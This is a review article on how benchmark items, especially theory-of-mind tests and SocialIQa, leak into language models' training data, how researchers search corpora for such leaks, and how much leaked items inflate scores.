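# Benchmark leakage from pretraining data and its effect on language models' social-intelligence scores

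## How tests get into training data, and which social tests are exposed

A large language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train the model on trillions of tokens, most of them from the public web, and then measure its performance with benchmarks. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains that a benchmark consists of inputs, the desired outputs and a way to grade performance. The usual grade is accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Most benchmarks are also on the public web. Leakage, which many papers call contamination, is the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in a model's training data.

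Leakage is a particular worry for tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. In one of the best-known tests, from 1983, a boy called Maxi and his mother keep chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look when he comes home. In the original study, by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, none of the three- to four-year-olds correctly picked the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds (cited in Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, 2026). A language model that answers "blue" may have taken into account that Maxi didn't see the chocolate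 being moved, or it may be repeating an answer published in books and on web pages over the past forty years.

The items in a test are a sample of many similar situations, and the score estimates how the model would do on the situations left out. The estimate works only if the tested items are no different for the model than the untested ones. If the model was trained on the test items, a high score may hold only for those items. The part of a score that comes from having seen the test is called inflation. Measuring it directly would require a second copy of the model trained without the test, and for most models no such copy exists.

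### From web crawl to finished model

Most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its data, so its models make a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a pretraining corpus, the body of text on which a model first learns to predict tokens. They began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 dumps of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, up to the end of 2024. They used simple rules to remove spam, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. They then cut long passages that recur across pages and used classifiers to sort the remaining text into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. The final mix, which repeats the highest-graded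 pages up to seven times, contains 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% are from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub.

None of those steps is designed to detect tests, and some may make tests more likely to stay in the data. The pass that deletes recurring passages acts only on stretches of 500 bytes or more. The Maxi story, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues print it, is under 300 characters, so every copy would stay even if a thousand otherwise different pages quoted it. The quality classifier was trained partly on chat logs and collections of questions with answers as examples of "good" text. A page of test questions with worked answers closely resembles those examples, so the classifier probably scores it highly. This is a plausible inference from the recipe, and Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier work on how quality filters affect leakage.

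Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Olmo 3 then goes through a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it questions and answers, and a shorter stage on long documents. The developers then train separate instruct and reasoning models from the result. Instruct models learn to give short, direct replies to requests. Reasoning models, which the Allen Institute labels "Think", learn to write out many intermediate steps before the answer. Both kinds are trained first to imitate example answers, then on comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

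Whether a model is a base, instruct or reasoning variant matters when interpreting its score, partly because researchers often test the variants differently. To compare all three in the same way, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the two possible locations as the next word of the story, whereas many other tests grade a written reply. Leakage can also enter at any stage of training, so a reasoning model may have seen a test that its base model did not. Late exposure may matter more. Ettinger and colleagues searched for leaked tests in the midtraining and long-document stages, citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

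### The forms leakage takes

*Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), defines contamination as exposure to benchmark data during training that leads to distorted results. This definition combines a cause and an effect, but one can occur without the other, as a later example shows. The survey's ranking of exposure by severity is more useful. The mildest level is text on the same topic or from the same source as the test, followed by information about the test, such as how often each answer is correct, then the test items without answers, and finally the items with answers. More severe exposure is also easier to detect.

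The Maxi story illustrates most forms of leakage. A lecturer's handout that prints the story and leaves the question for the class to answer leaks only the question. A textbook that also explains why the blue cupboard is correct leaks the question and its answer. A German website that swaps the chocolate for a toy car leaks a translated paraphrase, which a search for the English wording will miss.

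Many benchmarks also include a training split, a set of questions written by the same process as the test questions. SocialIQa, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday social situations, has roughly 30,000 training questions. Its makers published them for training, so a developer who uses them breaks no rule, but the resulting score is not comparable with that of a model that never trained on them. The effect can be large. *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering* (Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi, 2019) reports that the language model GPT-2 got about 42% of SocialIQa's test questions right without training on the benchmark, while RoBERTa, another model of that period, got 77% after training on it. They are different models, so the training does not explain the whole gap.

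Script familiarity is knowledge of a test's standard plot and usual answer, which a model can pick up without seeing any of the test's items. In the standard plot, someone puts an object down and leaves, and someone else moves it. The usual answer is that the first person will look in the original place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found none of 192 variants of such stories, written for a 2023 study, in the training data of the Olmo models. They still suspect that one of those models had learned the test's general structure and was matching the pattern, since the items follow the classic format closely and the model did badly when the character had seen the move. Whether to call this leakage is partly a matter of taste, since people also learn from stories. But it casts the same doubt on a score as a leaked item does, and searching for exact matches can't settle it.

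### The routes

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways test items get into training data: crawlers collect the files in a benchmark's repository, blog posts and teaching materials reproduce the problems, instruction datasets take in benchmark-like questions, and some developers add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Social tests can leak in any of these ways, and there are other routes.

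Dataset repositories are the obvious route into training data, because researchers post their test items on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub so that others can repeat the work. But a web crawl can include a repository page without capturing the items on it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked up known links to their false-belief items in Common Crawl's index and got seven hits, none of which contained the items. The archive's pages load their contents with JavaScript, and the crawler had stored only the text that appears without it.

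Papers and textbooks print test items as illustrations, often with the answers. Bosselut and colleagues include a table of four SocialIQa questions with the correct options ticked, and Stoltz and colleagues reproduce a problem from a well-known mathematics benchmark with its solution. Kouwenhoven and colleagues excluded academic papers from their search because they thought them very unlikely to contain their items word for word. That seems a little hasty, since their own appendix gives one of the scenarios almost in full. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the Olmo 3 mix, so many items could enter training data this way. A few sample items will hardly change a score on a benchmark of thousands, but they may be most of a classic psychological test that consists of a few stories.

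Some test items are based on a source text, which can leak even when the items do not. *SocialIQA* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, based its situations and questions on ATOMIC, a large collection of statements about 24,000 short events and their causes and effects. An entry might record that a person who pays for somebody else's meal is generous. A model trained on ATOMIC has therefore seen the knowledge behind the questions in nearly the form needed to answer them. Bosselut and colleagues, who trained a model on ATOMIC and tested it on SocialIQa, excluded every entry that had seeded an evaluation item, but a web crawl does not filter out such entries.

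Test material can also reach training data through datasets built from the test. *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation* (2021) describes giving crowd workers situations from SocialIQa as prompts for new conversations. The resulting dataset omits the questions and answer options, but training on it still exposes a model to the opening sentences of benchmark items, followed by dialogue that acts out what might happen next. A search for the full items would probably not detect this overlap.

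Instruction collections may be the most efficient way for tests to get into training data. FLAN, a widely used one, uses templates to rewrite existing language datasets, many of them benchmarks, as requests with replies. It supplies 5% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, about five billion tokens. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining sources for benchmark items, much of what they found was in existing datasets such as FLAN and Nemotron, a set of synthetic questions and answers. They found whole validation or test splits, with template wording inserted between the original fields. They removed the matches from the final midtraining mix, including more than 60,000 training examples from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. But their tool searches only for benchmarks in their own evaluation suite. SocialIQa is in the suite, while the scores they report for it include no false-belief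 test.

Dates can rule out some leakage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that most of the FLAN data in Olmo's mix comes from the 2021 edition, which cannot contain items written for a 2023 study. The date does not rule out leakage of a story from 1983.

Researchers can leak a test by typing it into a commercial chatbot. As Stoltz and colleagues note, OpenAI may use the prompts of ordinary ChatGPT users to train later models unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on prompts from enterprise customers or from programmers who connect to the model directly. A psychologist who pastes in twenty unpublished stories and then tells the chatbot which answers were wrong has given the company both the test items and the answer key. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, a 2024 paper by Balloccu and colleagues, examines contamination in closed-source models. Leaks through chatbots are the hardest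 kind to check from outside because the logs belong to the company.

Developers now use one model to write training text for another, which makes it harder to tell practice from leakage. For each of the 7,500 problems in the training split of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems with solutions. In a trial run, a mix of half this material and half web text raised the score on MATH by 13.2 points. They disclose that they aimed the data at the benchmark, and they used only its training split. But the same method applied to the Sally–Anne story would produce 100 false-belief stories with new names and objects, and a search for shared wording might find none of them. A model that has memorised a test could also reproduce test items in the training text it writes, without being asked to.

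### Answers found during the test

All these routes work by changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An agent that can search the web can also look up an answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of this: the search may return addresses that point to the benchmark, the question's text or source passage without the answer, or the question and answer together.

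They studied six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, an older benchmark drawn from medical entrance exams, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. When it had encountered the answer, it scored 97.5% on MedMCQA, compared with 87% overall, and 73% on the much harder MedXpertQA, compared with 41% overall. They estimate that the overall inflation is much smaller, at most 4%, assuming that questions with a leak are about as hard as those without. The mechanism is not specific to medicine, and a false-belief story with its explanation is at least as easy to find online as an exam question.

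Leakage during search is easier to detect and prevent than leakage in training. The agent's log shows which pages it opened, and a sandbox without web access prevents the leak, whereas nothing done at test time removes an item from a model's weights. A test published after a model's training ended cannot have leaked into that training, but an agent with web access can find it as soon as it is online.

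### The social tests

Most of the tests that recur in research on leakage come from developmental or clinical psychology, but two, ToMi and SocialIQa, were built to test machines.

| Test | What it asks | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maxi story (1983) | An object changes place while its owner is away. Where will he look? | The old place |
| Sally–Anne (1985) | The same plot with two dolls: Sally leaves a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look? | The basket |
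| Unexpected contents (1986) | A container holds something other than its outside suggests. What does a person who has not looked inside think it holds? | What the outside suggests |
| ToMi | Stories generated from templates, in which people move objects between containers. Where is the object, where will a character look, and where does one character think another will look? | A short answer that matches the key |
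| SocialIQa (2019) | A short everyday situation, a question and three answers | The option in the key; guessing gives 33.3% |
| Faux pas (1999) | Somebody says something awkward or hurtful without realising it. Did anyone say something they should not have, and why? | A free answer that a grader accepts |
| Hinting task | A character drops a hint. What does the character really mean? | A free answer that a grader accepts |
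| Strange stories (1994) | A character says something untrue, as a lie, a white lie or a joke. Why? | A free answer that a grader accepts |

The Maxi, Sally–Anne and unexpected-contents tests are false-belief tests, which ask what a character who has missed something believes or will do. Each can be paired with a true-belief control, in which the character sees the change and the correct answer flips. A model that always names the old location gets full marks on Maxi and zero on the control, so a false-belief score reported without a control score is hard to interpret. The three tests with free answers need a grader, which is now often another language model. Xu and colleagues warn that a grading model can also be contaminated.

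Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sort social tests by the mental states involved. They place ToMi under beliefs, both about the world and about another character's beliefs, and SocialIQa under intentions and emotions. SocialIQa is not a false-belief test, and a score on one of these tests is weak evidence of ability on the other.

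Many model reports include SocialIQa, which has about 38,000 questions. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), which used the 1,954 questions in the development set, describes nine kinds of question. Six concern the main person in the situation, such as what that person needed beforehand or will do next, and three concern how the others are affected. In one item, a person called Jesse drives Ash to the airport without trouble, and the question is how Jesse feels afterwards. The answer marked correct is "drained". The other two options are actions, not feelings, so a reader can choose it by elimination while doubting that Jesse was drained.

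Bosselut and colleagues report that people scored 84.4% on the test set, at a time when GPT-2 was not far above chance. By 2025, ten of the twelve larger base models that Ettinger and colleagues compared scored between 81% and 87%. The two sets of figures come from different ways of putting the question to the model, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, base models now score about as well as people on a test whose practice questions have been public since 2019, and the score alone doesn't show whether this comes from social understanding or from practice.

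The classic tests are exposed for other reasons. Even the younger ones, such as the strange stories (1994) and the faux pas test (1999), had decades online before the current models were trained. They are also short and famous, and any introduction to child psychology is likely to retell at least one. The false-belief tests share a single plot, which probably exposes them the most. Someone who has learned the answer to Sally–Anne can answer Maxi, most of ToMi and nearly any new story written on the same pattern, whereas learning one SocialIQa item helps little with the next.

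### Exposure, inflation and validity

Judging a social score therefore involves three separate questions. Exposure is whether the training data contained the test or something close to it. Inflation is how many points exposure added. Validity is whether the test would measure social ability even in a model that had not been trained on it.

Searching the training data for a test's items does not settle whether its scores are inflated or can be trusted. Ettinger and colleagues found the whole of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in their midtraining data, but their model did slightly better after they removed it, so the leak had not inflated its score. They cite another team's explanation that the leaked copies had a different format from the test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for exposure to their exact false-belief items and found none. The answers still followed a stereotyped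 pattern, strongly affected by whether the question contained the word "thinks", so the search result would have been a poor reason to trust the score.

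## Searching the training data for the test

Anyone with access to a model's training data can search it for the test in four steps. They first compare the test's release date with the date of the newest training text. They then check whether the data includes the web pages and datasets that contain the test, and match the test items against the training text. Finally, they compare the model's score on the items they found with its score on the rest. The first three steps concern the model's exposure to the test, and only the last bears on whether its score is inflated. Outsiders can take all four steps for the few models with public training data, but they depend on what the developer reports for the others.

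### Dates and addresses

A model's cutoff is the date of its newest training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) puts the end of Llama 3's pretraining data at the end of 2023, so SocialIQa, published in 2019, could have entered the data during the four years in between. A test newer than the cutoff can still leak if its items are older than the test. This happens fairly often because test makers collect questions from the web, and *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the causes of the leaks it found. New tests also leak quickly. The same paper reports that none of the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, appeared in two corpora that end in 2020 and 2022, but three appeared in a crawl from January 2025. A date check should also cover the later training stages, which may use newer text than pretraining.

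If the dates leave a leak possible, a researcher can next check whether Common Crawl stored pages from the web addresses where the test is known to be posted. Its public index lists the stored pages, so this doesn't require downloading any text. A corpus is also a mix of named datasets, some of which can be ruled out by their dates or contents. But a lookup covers only the addresses on the researcher's list, so it would miss a copy that a student posted somewhere else.

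### Matching the text

Searching for exact copies of whole test items gives few false alarms, but it misses a copy if even one name has been changed. Most researchers therefore search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. When the same n-gram occurs in both the test item and the training text, the match is called n-gram overlap.

The details matter a good deal. Suppose an item is 40 tokens long. A run of 12 of its tokens also occurs in a blog post, a separate run of 8 occurs in a novel, and nothing else matches. With n set to 8, there are at least three ways to score the item:

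- The share of its tokens that lie inside a match is 20 out of 40, or 50%.
- The share of its n-grams that match is 18%. The item contains 33 overlapping runs of 8 tokens, of which five lie in the blog post's run and one in the novel's.
- The longest single match covers 12 of the 40 tokens, or 30%.

A researcher who flags every item above 40% will flag this one when counting tokens but not when counting n-grams or taking the longest match, even though the item and the corpus are the same.

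In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared these measures, and a fourth that tolerates small mismatches, on 13 benchmarks including SocialIQa. They used four sizes of Llama 1, Meta's first Llama family, and three of Pythia, a research family trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Since nobody knows which items leaked, they considered a measure good if it flagged items on which the model has an advantage.

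By that standard, the longest match did best overall. It mostly avoids flagging items that look familiar only because they contain several stock phrases from different documents. Of n = 8, 10, 13 and 20, n = 8 was best almost everywhere. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, 67.9% of items had some match with Llama 1's corpus at n = 8 but only 33.8% did at n = 10, and the largest model did better on the items that n = 10 missed. A single occurrence in the corpus was enough to count. Allowing mismatched tokens made almost no difference, perhaps because this covered only swapped tokens, not inserted or deleted ones.

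Many checks also lowercase the text and remove punctuation first, so that a copy with different formatting still matches. This is usually harmless, though on one trivia benchmark the measures that skipped this step worked better for Pythia.

The best threshold ranged from 4% to 40% depending on the benchmark and the model. At a threshold of zero, a school mathematics problem counts as leaked because some web page contains a phrase like "a mosaic with chips of". At a high threshold, partly altered copies pass as clean. Because no single setting works everywhere, a percentage of leaked items is hard to interpret without n, the measure and the threshold.

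Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their standard has drawbacks. A measure that happened to pick out easy items would look excellent under it. The method also treats matches as false alarms if a model saw the items but gained nothing from them.

### From GPT-3 to open corpora

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI made this kind of check common practice with their 2020 report on GPT-3. They flagged any item that shared even one sequence of n words with the training data, where n ranged from 8 to 13 depending on the benchmark. The unflagged items formed the clean subset. They flagged 45% of the Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean subset.

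In a summary of earlier checks, Singh and colleagues report that the effect on GPT-3's other benchmarks ranged from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 9.8. Seeing a question in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at answering it, so on the benchmarks with losses, the flagged items were probably harder than the clean ones. Flagged items can also be easier than clean ones, which can look like inflation.

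Later developers each chose their own rule. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for three random 50-character strings from each item. For Llama 2, Meta looked for runs of at least ten tokens, allowing up to four mismatches, and found gains of roughly one to three points on two benchmarks and none on five others. Singh and colleagues think several such reports understated the problem because their search settings missed real leaks. For the largest Llama 1 model, they estimated gains of 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems.

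Meanwhile, researchers outside the companies began to search public corpora. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found benchmark items in C4, a cleaned web crawl that Google had built to train its own models. Larger searches were difficult because scanning tens of terabytes for each question takes far too long. They needed an index, and the indexes were often bigger than the text. One common kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list, so a program can find them quickly, as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. In an earlier system, this index took up six times as much space as the text.

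Xu, Liu and colleagues borrowed a compressed index from genetics, the FM-index, which takes up 44% as much space as the text and can reconstruct passages on request. They used it to index 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. A search takes seconds, and they have put the search tool online, so a reader who doubts a test can search for a sentence from one of its stories.

They then checked up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in the corpus. For DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection from a decade of web crawls, 40.1% of the items from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty, as were 27.7% of those from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

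### From flagged items to points

A count of matches does not give the number of points gained. For that, researchers compare scores. Let c be the share of items flagged, and call the model's accuracy on the two groups "flagged" and "clean". The score on the whole benchmark is a weighted average:

score = (1 − c) × clean + c × flagged

Singh and colleagues define the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean subset. Subtracting "clean" from both sides gives:

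gain = c × (flagged − clean)

Suppose the search flags 40% of the items, and the model gets 92% of those right and 82% of the clean ones. Its total score is 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 92 = 86%, a gain of 4 points over its score on the clean items. The gap between the flagged and clean items is 10 points, so reporting the gap as the gain would make the problem look two and a half times as large.

The Llama Team uses the same definition as Singh and colleagues. It flags an item if a large enough share of its tokens lies inside 8-token matches, and for each benchmark it chooses the threshold that yields the largest significant gain across three model sizes. For SocialIQa it flags 63% of the items and estimates gains of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 points for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Dividing the gain by the flagged share recovers the gap, which for the largest model is 2.6 / 0.63, or about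 4.1 points.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, largest Llama 3 model | Implied gap between flagged and clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Hard | 95% | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| PIQA | 55% | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| SocialIQa | 63% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 21% | 2.6 | 12.4 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 0.8 | 1.5 |

SocialIQa and OpenBookQA, a science quiz, have the same estimated gain. But the gap on OpenBookQA is three times as wide, which fits fewer items helping the model more. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the team flagged over half of the items, but the model did barely better on them.

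The estimate fails when a search flags nearly every item, because the clean subset is then too small to give a reliable score. The team gives no figures for MMLU or HumanEval for this reason. The estimate also assumes that flagged and clean items would be equally hard for a model that had seen neither, which the procedure doesn't check.

### SocialIQa in four searches

Researchers have searched training data for SocialIQa more often than for the other social tests, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found little overlap between SocialIQa and FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They measured this overlap before running training experiments on the effects of leaks.

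| Search | Training text | What counts as a match | Result for SocialIQa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Llama 1's corpus and the Pile | Four measures based on runs of 8 tokens | Up to about half the items flagged, with no significant gain in any of seven models |
| The Llama Team | Llama 3's corpus, about 15 trillion tokens | Share of tokens inside 8-token matches | 63% flagged, gains of 2.0 to 2.6 points |
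| Bordt and colleagues | 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu | Longest common string as a share of the question | Little overlap |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues | The Pile, DCLM-baseline and two crawls from 2025 | At least 80% of 50-character strings | 0%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 4.4% of items |

Most of the disagreement about exposure comes from what each search counts as a match. Eight tokens are about six words. SocialIQa's items are short, plain sentences about everyday events, followed by one of a few stock questions, so many of them will share six words with some page among billions. A measure that adds up such fragments can flag half the benchmark, while one that requires a single long match, or a match to nearly the whole text, finds almost nothing. Both results are accurate, but the 63% is poor evidence that Llama 3 saw 63% of the test, because the matches are probably largely phrases that anyone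 might write.

The searches also cover different text. The FineWeb-Edu sample is less than 1% of the size of Llama 3's corpus and leaves out most of the web. Bordt and colleagues took their questions from SocialIQa's training split and discarded nearly nine in ten as possible near-duplicates of each other. Their result therefore covers about 3,600 training questions and no test questions.

Leakage can change sharply from one crawl to the next, so a clean result for last year's corpus does not show that this year's is clean. Xu, Liu and colleagues found 2 of 1,000 SocialIQa items in the January 2025 crawl and 44 in the next crawl they checked, also from 2025. Between the same two crawls, the share of SQuAD items found rose from 2.7% to 33%, while the share for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. Swings like these could come from a handful of pages that each hold many items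 and appear in only one of the crawls.

Meta's team reports gains of two to three points, while Singh and colleagues report no significant gains. Both can be true, because even a fairly large gain could fall short of significance here. Singh and colleagues divide each gain by its standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single items and N is the number of clean items. The version of SocialIQa they used has about 1,950 questions. If half are flagged, N is about 975, and with σ near its maximum of 0.5, the standard error is about 1.6 points. A gain would have to exceed three points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 2.6 points.

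The same arithmetic makes Llama 3's gain of 2.6 points look less certain. If its benchmark was the same size, flagging 63% leaves about 720 clean items, and the standard error is between 1.5 and 1.9 points, depending on the model's accuracy. The formula somewhat overstates the error, because the clean items are also part of the whole benchmark. Correcting for this multiplies the error by √c, where c is the flagged share, and reduces it to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The gain is then about two standard errors from zero, but it was measured at a threshold chosen to make it large. The results for the three model sizes agree, but all three models answered the same questions, so they will all show a gain if the flagged questions are slightly easier.

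The models may also really differ in how much they benefit from leaked items. Singh and colleagues found that stronger models often gain more from the same leaked items, and Llama 3 is much stronger than Llama 1 or Pythia. The searches suggest that word-for-word overlap added zero to three points to this generation's SocialIQa scores. They don't cover what a model learned from the benchmark's roughly 30,000 training questions, the ATOMIC statements those questions were based on, or reworded copies.

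### An audit of a false-belief battery

Kouwenhoven and colleagues applied the steps to a psychological test. Its 192 items are 12 false-belief scenarios in 16 versions each. They audited three model families with public training data: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and K2-V2.

They first ruled out mathematics pages, proofs, code, Wikipedia and academic papers, which seemed very unlikely to contain the stories word for word. That left the web crawl and FLAN, the collection of rewritten datasets. They searched the crawl for the battery's known addresses, which lead to the research archive Open Science Framework and to copies of its pages at the Internet Archive. This search returned the seven hits that contained no items.

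The date check had not ruled out that FLAN's 2022 edition contained the test. The post-training data also includes FLAN, so the researchers searched that data for exact copies of each story, the two attention-check questions, and the first test question. The search covered 437,000 training conversations for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3, took about 45 minutes, and found no copies.

This check goes further than most studies of theory of mind in language models, and it makes a verbatim leak unlikely. But the researchers never searched the pretraining text itself for the stories, because they considered it too large. Their address list may also be incomplete, since the battery later became part of a bigger collection called EPITOME, and copies of that would be at other addresses. The FM-index now makes a full search feasible, but an exact search for a whole story would miss any copy that differs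 by a single word.

The audit is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that the battery can safely serve as a true test of general theory of mind. It covers only some of the 17 models they tested, since the makers of Gemma, Qwen and Llama do not publish their training data, and it does not address script familiarity.

### Harmless matches and missed copies

Text matching produces both false positives and false negatives. Xu, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the items appeared with the question and correct answer as in the benchmark, 2.1% with the answer in ordinary prose, and 10.9% with the question but no answer. About 1% were coincidences. For example, a benchmark question about where you buy vegetables also appears in an unrelated list of lines of dialogue. In the January 2025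 crawl, 58% appeared with the question and answer, and 30.2% with the question but no answer.

Their threshold of 80% keeps coincidental matches rare, but looser settings let in many more, especially when a benchmark takes its text from other sources. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and Bordt and colleagues found many of the passages in FineWeb-Edu. But the passage is the same whichever answer is correct, so training on it is no more cheating than training on an encyclopedia. In another case they found a leaked science question about building an icehouse, with all four options but no indication of which was right.

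Missed copies are harder to count because the search doesn't find them. Singh and colleagues give a borderline example from GSM8K. The problem involves 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest training text has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The match covers under 12% of the problem, and many checks would therefore classify it as clean. The two larger Llama 1 models solved it and the two smaller ones did not. The repeated number of motorcycles suggests that a reworked copy was in the data, although one problem can't prove this.

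### Searching by meaning

The most thorough search so far looked for reworked copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) look for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that are worded differently from a test item but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Soft contamination is training on such examples.

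The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model turned each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each benchmark item, they retrieved the training texts with the closest embeddings. Because two texts can share a topic but pose different problems, they had a second model judge whether each pair was a true duplicate. They compared its judgments with their own on 190 pairs. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates, but it missed up to 30% of the cases in which one problem was part of the other.

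The results differed widely across four benchmarks:

- MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate for every item.
- CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, had one for 75.9% of items, with easier problems more likely to have one.
- ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, had few semantic duplicates. But at least 49.5% of its items were in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data word for word, and the developers have since corrected this.
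- MuSR, from which the researchers took 250 long murder mysteries, had none.

They then ran published filters over the duplicates from the two programming benchmarks. The best single filter, GPT-4's search for 50-character strings, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.27% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.57%. A developer can therefore apply every standard check and still leave nearly all of the duplicates in place.

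It is less clear whether all of this should count as contamination. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise any Python course might set. The study's definition therefore counts ordinary teaching material for beginners as a duplicate of a beginners' test. This definition helps predict scores, but it makes it hard to distinguish having seen the test from having studied the subject.

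To find out whether semantic duplicates raise scores, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote the worked answers in the training examples. Some runs used exact copies and others used newly generated duplicates, such as murder mysteries retold from the same clues. For comparison, they trained the model on the texts from Olmo's data that were closest in embedding but were not duplicates.

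| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies (seen half / unseen half) | After semantic duplicates (seen half / unseen half) | After similar texts that are not duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.7–87.5% / 86.0–87.9% | 65.3–68.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28.0–39.2% / 28.4–36.8% | 22.9% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 48.8% |

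On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points whether it was trained on exact copies or retellings, and it improved just as much on mysteries it had not been trained on in any form. That second gain can't come from memory of particular answers, so the model learned how to do this benchmark. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly with the copied items, while semantic duplicates helped with both the duplicated half and the held-out half. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates had little effect, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores.

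The researchers call such gains shallow generalisation when they extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to other tests of the same ability. This part of the argument is weaker. The comparison test for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, and the model stayed at about 28% on it, close to the 24% expected from guessing. A test this hard for the model is poorly suited to showing improvement. For ZebraLogic, they used science questions, which have little to do with logic grids. The pattern did not hold for MBPP, where semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like an improvement in the model's programming ability.

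A further experiment used a smaller share of duplicates. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then trained a second version of each with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates outscored the clean ones on the other 125 mysteries by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. Exact copies helped the two Qwen models about as much as semantic duplicates did, but gave Olmo 3 no advantage on the unseen mysteries.

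Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as natural, but the rate comes from simple Python exercises, which are everywhere in training data, and they applied it to murder mysteries, of which they had found no duplicates. They duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so 5% of the training set was about MuSR. The experiment shows what happens to a benchmark whose problems are as common in the data as beginners' programming tasks, so it isn't evidence that MuSR scores are inflated in practice.

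None of the study's benchmarks is a social test. One part of MuSR is close to a false-belief test: people move objects, and the question is where somebody would look for one. The researchers left it out because the published files lack the material needed to generate duplicates. Under their definition, nearly every retelling of the classic false-belief stories in a textbook or blog post would count as a duplicate of nearly every item, because these stories share one plot and one solution. That would leave no clean subset for comparison, so the gain formula could not be applied.

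## Testing a model for memory of the test

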